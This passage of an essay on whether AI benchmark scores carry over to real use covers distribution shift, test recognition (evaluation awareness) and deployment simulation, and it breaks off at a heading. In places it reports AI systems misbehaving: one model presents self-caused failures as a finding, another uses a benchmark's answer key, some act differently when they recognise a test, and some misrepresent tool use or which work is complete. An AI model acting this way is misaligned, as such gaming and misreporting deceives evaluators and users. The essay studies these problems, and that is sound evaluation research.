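The weight w(x) is an input's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. Each common clause gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each rare clause gets 0.4/0.1, or 4. The model's 9 errors on common clauses then count as 6, and its 31 errors on rare clauses count as 124, for a total of 130 errors in 1,000 clauses.

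The corrected figure of 87% is less precise than the original 96%, because it depends heavily on only 100 rare clauses. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 91%, three times as wide as the original's. The corrected figure also depends on how the evaluator sorted the clauses into groups. If the rare clauses in clients' leases are harder than those on the benchmark, the system is less accurate on them, and 87% is too high.

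Reweighting also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input met in use must have appeared in the test. Suppose that 20% of the clients' clauses are handwritten additions, which the benchmark never contained. P_test is then zero for those clauses, and the weight would require dividing by zero. Even if the model is still right on 96% of the other clauses, it might be wrong on all the handwritten ones or right on all of them:

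0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.77

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.97

The evaluator can conclude from the score only that accuracy is between about 77% and 97%. Testing more printed clauses would not narrow that range.

AI systems often do much better at some kinds of work than at others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. An average of the two results would be of little use to a team that does only one of these kinds of work. An MIT study covered by Fortune (2026) found that models had lower average success rates in legal and IT work than in the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance jobs. In medicine, the review *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*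 found that chatbots were mostly accurate on common, factual questions and less accurate on complex or rare diseases. The invented example has the same pattern, which makes a benchmark of typical items a poor guide for anyone whose cases are unusual.

### What unlabelled contracts can reveal

The service may have thousands of clients' contracts on file but no lawyers' labels for them. If the evaluator assumes that only label shift has occurred, the contracts are enough. In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola showed how to estimate the new proportions of the labels from a model's outputs. Suppose the model flags 24.8% of the clients' clauses. On the benchmark it flagged 78% of unfair clauses and 2% of fair ones, so if π is the share of unfair clauses among the clients',

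0.78π + 0.02(1 − π) = 0.248

This gives π = 0.30, and accuracy is 92%, as before.

But the flags could have another explanation. Perhaps only 10% of the clauses are unfair, as on the benchmark, and the unfamiliar language of leases makes the model flag 19% of the fair ones by mistake. The model would still flag 24.8% of all clauses, but its accuracy would be only 81%. The evaluator can't tell from the flags which explanation is right.

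Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in 2022 that this difficulty is general. Nobody can identify a model's accuracy in deployment from labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data without assumptions about how the two distributions differ. They showed that identifying this accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for the deployment data, which would amount to solving the task.

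They also proposed a practical method. The evaluator finds a level of confidence that the model exceeds on exactly as many test items as it gets right, here 960. The model's estimated accuracy in deployment is the share of deployment inputs on which it exceeds the same level. If it does so on 880 of 1,000 clauses from clients, the estimate is 88%. The method beat earlier ones on many datasets, but it would overestimate the accuracy of a model that is confidently wrong about leases. Their theorem implies that no method can avoid this kind of risk altogether.

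An evaluator might settle for a limit on the error instead of an estimate. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David and colleagues, in a 2010 paper on learning from different domains. For a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes,

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½d + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the test distribution. The second, ½d, measures how much the test and deployment inputs differ. Any two classifiers of the type being considered disagree at some rate on test inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d. The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of test and deployment error that any single classifier of this type could have. If the contract model's test error is 0.04, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.02, its deployment error is at most 0.16.

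The evaluator can estimate d from unlabelled contracts, but estimating λ requires correct labels from deployment, because λ includes the error rate there. Leaving λ out would be a mistake, because it may be large even when the inputs look identical. For example, if a clause is fair on a website but unfair in a lease, and the model sees only the clause, no single classifier can be right about both. The bound is also often too loose to be useful. For very flexible models, some pair of classifiers may agree on nearly all the test inputs and disagree on nearly all the deployment inputs, and the limit on the error can then exceed 100%.

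An evaluator might reasonably guess that λ is small, because a good lawyer can judge leases and websites' terms by much the same principles. But that guess relies on knowledge of contracts, not on the 1,000 test results.

### The extrapolator's circle

Each of these methods assumes that deployment resembles the test in some respect, such as the model's accuracy on each kind of clause. But to know that this is true, the evaluator seems to need to know how the model performs in deployment, which is what the test was meant to establish.

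Philosophers of science have discussed this problem in medicine. Toxicologists test substances on animals because they can't test them on people. The results apply to people only if the animals are similar in the respects that matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that similarity without already knowing what the substance does to people. Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He credits the objection to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, who used it against animal research.

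Steel's solution is to learn how the substance works in the animal and then compare only the steps where the species are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant. Researchers traced how the animals' bodies process the poison and found that people were more like rats than like mice at the steps where differences were likely. This gave them a reason, without feeding anyone the poison, to expect that it would cause cancer in people. Steel adds that researchers can often skip the early steps. If an early difference could affect the outcome only by changing a later step, it is enough to compare the later one.

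A client photographs a lease, software turns the photograph into text, the model judges the text, and the client reads the verdict and decides what to do. Crumpled paper, bad light and old phones can affect the model's verdict only by changing the text it receives. The evaluator can therefore compare the extracted text with the original leases, and if the text is accurate, they don't need to investigate phones. They can do this without knowing how accurate the model is on leases.

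Steel's method works less well for the model's own step. Toxicologists knew a good deal about how livers process poisons, whereas evaluators usually know little about how a language model decides that a clause is unfair. So for this step they need some labelled examples from deployment. An evaluator who can label enough of the clients' clauses could simply test the model on those and would not need the benchmark. But a few labels tell the evaluator much more when combined with a benchmark. Suppose lawyers label 100 of the handwritten clauses and the model is right on 80. Its accuracy on such clauses is then probably between 72% and 88%. If it is still right on 96% of the rest, its overall accuracy is between about 91% and 94%, so the 100 labels have narrowed the range from 20 points to about three.

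The lawyers still have to confirm, with a smaller sample, that the 96% holds for the printed clauses. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require this kind of justification from developers who use tests to argue that a model is safe. The developers would have to list their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart think that without this justification, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

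They are concerned with dangerous capabilities, where developers infer inability from failure rather than ability from success. A developer who argues that a model can't help make a weapon because it failed an easier task assumes that success at the easier task is *necessary* for success at the dangerous one. The advice service needs success on the benchmark to be close to *sufficient* for success with clients. The same test may meet one condition and not the other. A model that can't judge single clauses will almost certainly be bad at reviewing whole leases, so the contract benchmark is a good way to reject models. Passing it is a much weaker reason to accept one, because a model can judge single clauses well and still miss how two of them interact.

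### Images collected a second time

Machine-learning researchers have directly measured how well scores transfer by running the same models on old and new data. In 2019, Recht and colleagues recreated the test set of ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, even though scores should transfer most easily between sets of photographs collected in the same way.

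Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain why Recht and colleagues rejected an obvious alternative, that researchers had tuned their models to the old images over years of competition. Tuning should have helped the newest models most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. The gap should therefore have grown over time, or at least not shrunk, but it was smaller for the newer, more accurate models. Recht and colleagues also asked people whether each image matched its label, and when they kept only the images that nearly everyone accepted, the drop disappeared. A choice about which images to include, which few readers of a score would hear about, could thus change the score by more than ten points.

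The order of the models hardly changed, however. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite several studies with similar results. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-labelling tasks, and their ranking stayed almost the same. Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) trained models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet. Six learning methods that had each improved results on ImageNet produced similar gains on ImageNot. The gaps between models are less stable than their order. They shrank when experts relabelled ImageNet's images and allowed several correct labels for each.

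In 2021, John Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern across a wider range of shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. They plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. When the axes were suitably rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line. Someone who knew the line could use a new model's ordinary test score to predict its score on the shifted data, even though the two scores were far apart.

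Miller and colleagues also found that the linear relationship was weaker for some shifts, including one between hospitals in images of tissue. Teney and colleagues later showed that the relationship can be negative on real datasets, meaning that the models with the best ordinary scores do worse on the shifted data. This can happen when a model improves its score by relying more on a shortcut that works only in the original data. A study may miss this trade-off if it compares only models selected for high ordinary scores.

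In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described a further limit, which they called *underspecification*. They trained copies of a model with the same data and method, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical scores on the ordinary test but differed much more on stress tests. For example, copies of a system for detecting eye disease performed differently on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The training data and the test did not determine which of many solutions with similar test scores a copy would learn, and some of those solutions worked better on images from the new camera.

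These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. The straight lines describe models whose accuracy ranges from poor to excellent, and over that range a model with a better score usually performs better elsewhere. The copies all had nearly the same score, so nobody could use it to tell which would do best. An evaluator can have some confidence that a model scoring 96% will outperform one scoring 70% elsewhere, but little that it will outperform one scoring 95.8%.

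### Models alone and models with users

When members of the public consult a chatbot, their behaviour affects the result, because they decide what to tell it and what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten short stories about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden terrible headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each story. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever they would normally use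 at home, mostly internet search.

Given the full stories, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

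The transcripts show that information was lost both during the conversations and when participants chose their final answers. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, which is less often than when the models were given all the information. One reason is that participants left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

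The models' responses were also at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model's response to one recommended emergency care, while its response to the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where the participants who used it scored below 20%. Across topics and models, exam scores were largely unrelated to participants' results.

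The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their choices of response were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story, either all ten chose the right response or none did. Their success at choosing a response was only weakly related to real participants' success at the same task, and for naming conditions there was no relation.

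Some features of the study probably exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it named any one condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also reading about an illness instead of having one, so they may have reported symptoms less fully than a worried patient would. The lack of correlation with exam scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because some topics had so few questions (only six for tinnitus) that their scores were too noisy to predict much. The study also provides little evidence on whether a far better model would help people more, since all three models date from 2024 and were of roughly similar quality. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using those models would do better.

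Still, the main comparison doesn't depend on the exam questions. With the same models and the same stories, results were far worse when members of the public used the models than when the models received the stories directly. Experts don't always use models well either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues isolated the first of the two losses by giving ChatGPT the kind of incomplete descriptions that people write when they try to diagnose themselves. Expert and lay judges both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers.

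The contract service could lose information in the same two places. A client may type in clause seven without the definition on page eleven that changes its meaning, or may read a correct warning and sign anyway. Both would make the 96% a poor predictor of how many clients avoid unfair contracts, even though neither is a fault in how the model judges the text it receives. An evaluator who wants to predict that number has to test the model with clients. Replaying past clients' messages through a new model would show how it handles incomplete questions, but not what people would do with its answers.

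### Benchmark leaders and real work

Epoch AI has compared leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a round in which graders checked each result against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements. If a person had submitted any of this work, they would have had to revise it.

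The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A benchmark that supplied a working experiment and asked for an analysis would not have tested whether GPT-6 Astra could set a suitable limit.

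These two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. So in October, two models with similar benchmark results did equally well at real work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the successors to both. None of the six, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

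Leading the index therefore did not guarantee that a model was good enough for one employer's work. Even the order of two models can depend on the kind of work. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the full index but lower on software engineering benchmarks alone, with 164 against 167. An index gives each kind of task a certain weight, and an employer with a different mix of work would need different weights.

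Reweighting may not be enough here, because real work can include things that no benchmark contains. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Florian Brand and Greg Burnham on benchmarks made from economically valuable tasks. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, progress on these benchmarks will correlate with economic usefulness, but the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A large part of many jobs is finding out what a colleague wants, or which of three old files is the right one, and a task that comes with all the necessary information does not test that ability.

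### When a ranking transfers

In the image studies, models often kept their ranking even when their absolute scores changed, but a different mix of inputs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second contract model is right on 95% of common clauses and 93% of rare ones.

| | Common clauses | Rare clauses | Benchmark (10% rare) | Clients (40% rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract model | 99% | 69% | 96% | 87% |
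| Rival | 95% | 93% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The contract model scores higher on the benchmark, but the rival is better for any service where more than about one in seven clauses are rare. A model that was better on both kinds of clause would have scored higher whatever the mix. An evaluator who wants to know whether a ranking will hold when the mix changes should therefore ask for results on each kind of item, not just the average.

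The other way to find out is to test transfer by experiment, as the image researchers did. The advice service could have lawyers label 300 clauses from its own files, then run eight models on those clauses and on the benchmark. Suppose each model scores six to twelve points lower on the service's clauses, nine on average. The evaluator could then predict that a ninth model with 96% on the benchmark will get about 87% of the clients' clauses right. The evaluator would not need to know why the scores drop, so this method also avoids the extrapolator's circle, but only for models like those already tried.

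Such a prediction has its own sampling problem because it generalises from eight models instead of 1,000 clauses. Models from the same few developers are not independent, and a new model that works differently may not follow the pattern. The pattern also holds only for the service's present clients and software. If clients start questioning the model directly, instead of staff typing in the clauses, the evaluator has to measure the drop again.

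## When a system recognises that it is being tested

Besides the differences in clients, contracts and law, the test itself creates a difference between the benchmark and deployment. The benchmark presents 1,000 clauses one after another, each with the same instruction to answer "fair" or "unfair", which no client does. If these signs of a test change how carefully the contract model works, its score is a poor guide to what it will do without them.

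Researchers call a model's recognition of such signs *evaluation awareness*. The term needn't imply consciousness. The argument in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the signs of a test affect what models do, as other parts of an input can. The paper says that the argument doesn't require models to be "aware" in any philosophically loaded sense.

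### Dispositions that change when someone tests them

A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. On the simplest analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would respond that way under those conditions. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. A machine called an electro-fink monitors a dead wire and makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it with a conductor will get a current, although the wire was dead until then. The machine can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead at every touch, so that no test reveals that it was live.

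Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. The lack of a disposition is finkish if the test would produce the disposition. Lewis notes that a machine that removes a disposition when it is tested need be no more remarkable than a sensitive circuit breaker, if it acts quickly instead of instantly.

A model that judged clauses well only when they looked like test items would resemble the dead wire, but the electro-fink responds to every conductor, so someone using the wire would get the same current as someone testing it. Evaluators worry about something closer to a machine that responds to an electrician's meter but not to a lamp, so that the meter would always show a current even though the lamp would never light.

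Philosophers disagree about how to describe Martin's wire. Lewis thinks that dispositions depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties and the laws of nature, so on his view the monitored wire is as dead as an identical unmonitored one. Choi and Gundersen reply that the monitored wire *is* disposed to conduct when touched, and lacks only the disposition to conduct when touched with no machine present. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, also questions whether Martin's wire is a counterexample. An evaluator can accept either description if they say which conditions they mean, since "disposed to flag unfair clauses" could refer to clauses in general or only to clauses that look like test items.

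The comparison with finks also needs care, because a test may change a model's state but normally doesn't change its underlying skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes finks from *masks*. Packing material around a glass is a mask, because it stops the glass from breaking although the glass is, on the usual view, still fragile. A model that has the skill to judge leases but uses it only when tested may be more like the packed glass than the dead wire.

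### Why a larger sample does not help

An evaluator who suspects that the 96% was due to chance can test the model on more clauses. But if the model's behaviour depends on whether an input looks like a test, more test items will only give a more precise estimate of its accuracy under test. Newly written clauses, which stop the model from relying on memorised answers, don't help if they are in the same format. Reweighting the results doesn't help either, because every input in the test looked like a test.

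Vishwarupe and colleagues make the point formally. Let P_T be a model's average score when a task comes in a test-like context, and P_D its average score when the same task comes in a context like ordinary use. The *evaluation differential* is

ED = P_T − P_D

They prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal this difference. Their proof compares two models. One always succeeds in test-like contexts and always fails in ordinary ones, so its ED is 1. The other succeeds half the time in both, so its ED is 0. Both models average 50% on an equal mix of the two kinds of context.

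This follows because many pairs of numbers have the same average. An ordinary benchmark may be even less informative, because if all its items look like test items, it measures P_T and provides no direct information about P_D. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes from Aristotle's account of character that a system's behaviour under sampled conditions doesn't uniquely identify the disposition that produced it.

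### Recognition and its effects

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to judge whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as evaluations, including tests of mathematics and programming. It classed only 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, many of them with users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

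A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked. In two groups of tests for misconduct, GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation.

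A system can also recognise a test without its written reasoning showing it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. They warn that such signs show only how the model represents its situation. Nobody had measured whether it also solved those problems differently.

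Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test provide better evidence about the effects of recognition. According to a summary of a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

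The effects of recognising a test are not always large. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes an experiment from one of Anthropic's safety reports in which researchers suppressed several internal signals associated with recognising a test. Suppressing one signal moderately increased misbehaviour, but suppressing the others had much smaller effects, as did random changes made for comparison. How often a model recognises tests is therefore a poor measure of how far its results are wrong.

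### What the model takes the test to be about

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured how often AI agents responded successfully in long test tasks that contained a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They then compared these results with decisions in production (actual use) that involved a comparable distinction.

All six models studied had lower success rates in the evaluations than in production. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better during tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose.

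Six models are too few to show that the mistaken views caused the gap, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told an agent about the evaluation. Telling it that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model's view of what the test measures therefore seems to matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested. A contract model might likewise flag fewer clauses if it thought the benchmark was checking for false alarms.

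Parts of these results may have other explanations. Telling an agent that a test concerns respect for restrictions strongly hints at what to do, so any improvement may come from clearer instructions. Telling it that it is in a test may have little effect if it has already recognised the test. The size of the gap also depends on how well Hsu and Arnesen matched the two sets of decisions, since real warnings may be easier to interpret than invented ones. Their results concern safety decisions, so they don't show that benchmarks generally underestimate what models can do.

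### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to make the test out of real use. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, discarding the existing model's reply and everything that followed.
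3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misconduct. A grading model then applies fixed instructions to every reply, and the proportion it marks as misconduct becomes the forecast for that kind.
5. If OpenAI releases the new model, researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The method removed most signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as evaluations. Williams and colleagues also measured how often the model, in its reasoning, mentioned an alignment evaluation or discussed how others were overseeing its work. Both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, and far below those in conventional alignment tests.

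In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. They finalised these forecasts before looking at the production figures, though they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

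The researchers compared the simulation with a conventional test made of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods had made a prediction. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the conventional test did so in seven.

The simulation had more trouble beating the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, because many of the rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. This advantage matters because a forecast is most useful when something is about to change, but it rests on only 11 cases.

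The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from its own deployment with its replies to older ones. Using older conversations made comparatively little difference. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the software in production. The researchers estimate that with perfectly realistic software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

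### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't normally see a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to have their conversations released in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

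Forecasts from public conversations were less accurate but still useful. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six kinds of misconduct most closely connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting which work was complete, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

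### What a replay leaves out

Old conversations can't include uses people haven't thought of yet. If a better model leads clients to upload whole leases instead of asking about single clauses, a replay of their old questions won't show how the model handles whole leases. OpenAI's study would have missed those uploads anyway, because it left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, although OpenAI saw no meaningful improvement when it tried several.

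Very rare events are also beyond its reach. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and separate conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is only

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or less than 10%. Tests designed to provoke rare failures are still necessary, even though models may recognise them more easily.

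Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because giving an unreleased model access to real files could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by agents inside OpenAI. At first, when a model was given a real and a simulated record and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses, among other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, nearly the 50% expected from guessing. But a realistic simulation of today's tools doesn't show what an agent would do with new ones.

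### From "can" to "will"

Most of these studies measure conduct, such as whether a model deceives a user, rather than capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capabilities from *propensities*, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways, and points out that success can depend on both. A system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people is less likely to succeed at persuasion. Similarly, a contract model may be able to connect a clause with a definition on page eleven but tend not to look for that definition unless the input resembles an exam.

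If the model judges clauses correctly during a test, it can do so under test conditions, whatever it does elsewhere. Recognition threatens the step from "can" to "will do so in use". Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by how well they survive a difference between test and use. Applied to the contract model, their scheme gives these results:

| Claim | What happens if behaviour differs between test and use |
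|---|---|
| The model can find unfair clauses under the test's conditions | The claim stands |
| The model will be right about 96% of clients' clauses | The score no longer supports an exact figure, though it may support a limit if the direction of the difference is known |
| The model will be right about at least 90% of clients' clauses | The claim is false if accuracy is more than six points lower in use |

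The evaluator could treat 96% as a minimum for similar clauses in use if the contract model did worse under test, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did, but as a maximum if it did better. In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, and its developer claims a rate of no more than 10% in use. If the signs of a test lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, more than double the claimed maximum.

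Even as evidence of what a model can do, a benchmark success counts only if the model did the task being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues still accept the result as evidence of what the model can do under the test's conditions. But the model answered those questions correctly without doing the research the test was meant to measure, so they are disguised cases.

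If recognising a test can lower a model's performance, a low score is also weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability. That matters more to a regulator worried about weapons than to the advice service.

The service's evaluator can measure the difference. They might divide 1,000 new clauses at random into two halves, then present one half in the benchmark's format and the other in messages like those clients send. Lawyers would grade all the answers by the same standard, without knowing which format each came from. Suppose the model gets 480 of 500 right (96%) in the benchmark's format and 465 of 500 (93%) in the clients'. The difference is three points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.8. More usefully, the evaluator has a direct estimate of the model's accuracy in the clients' format, with an interval from about 91% to 95%, and doesn't have to infer it from the benchmark.

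This works only if the imitation messages are convincing. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend asking people to sort test-like items from realistic ones without knowing their source, but they warn that a model may notice features that people miss. Real messages from past clients, used with permission, would carry less of this risk than invented ones.

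## How much evidence is enough for reliance

An evaluator who has tested the contract model on real client messages may have good grounds for estimating its accuracy. Premise 5 is that such grounds are good enough for knowledge. The safety condition suggested that an evaluator may know how often a model is right while a tenant doesn't know that the model's answer about a particular clause is right. Many philosophers go further and hold that no accuracy rate, however high, is enough for knowledge about a single case.

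### Lottery tickets and buses

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes Alfred, who knows only that Bert bought five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred concludes that Bert will lose, which is 95% probable, and Bert does lose. Thomson thinks it's clear that Alfred didn't know this in advance, and that he wouldn't have known it even if the organisers had sold a million tickets.

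Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two people who believe their lottery tickets lost and have the same chance of being wrong. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't heard the result. The second had better odds, perhaps one in a thousand, but has read in a newspaper that other numbers won. Allowing for misprints, the chance that the second ticket won is also one in a million. Most people would say that only the second holder knows their ticket lost.

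Courts make a similar distinction. Suppose a bus injures someone. A court may find against the Blue Bus Company if a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as one of the company's. It usually won't if the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, although the chance of a mistake is the same. Thomson discusses a similar case, in which a firm operates 60% of a town's taxis.

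Thomson thinks the difference is causal. A taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to a witness, but nothing about the accident explains the firm's share of the taxis. Enoch and colleagues appeal to sensitivity. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. They claim that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, but they don't insist that knowledge requires sensitivity.

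Numbers can also be evidence of the better kind. In Thomson's example, an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. A benchmark score is similar, because the model's accuracy helps to explain it. If the contract model's true accuracy had been 90%, it would have had less than one chance in a billion of scoring 960 or more. If the sample and labels are sound, the evaluator can therefore know roughly how accurate the model is on clauses of that kind.

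The tenant's position is different, because the model would have scored 960 whether or not clause seven of the lease is fair. A tenant who relies on the score alone is like Alfred. But the tenant also has the model's answer about clause seven, which may work like a witness's testimony, depending on whether the answer would have been different if the clause had been unfair. A model that never flags anything may be right 95% of the time, but its answer that a clause is fair is no better as evidence than the bus company's market share. Vandenburgh compares some machine-learning outputs to the Blue Bus evidence for this reason.

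### Whether a high probability is enough

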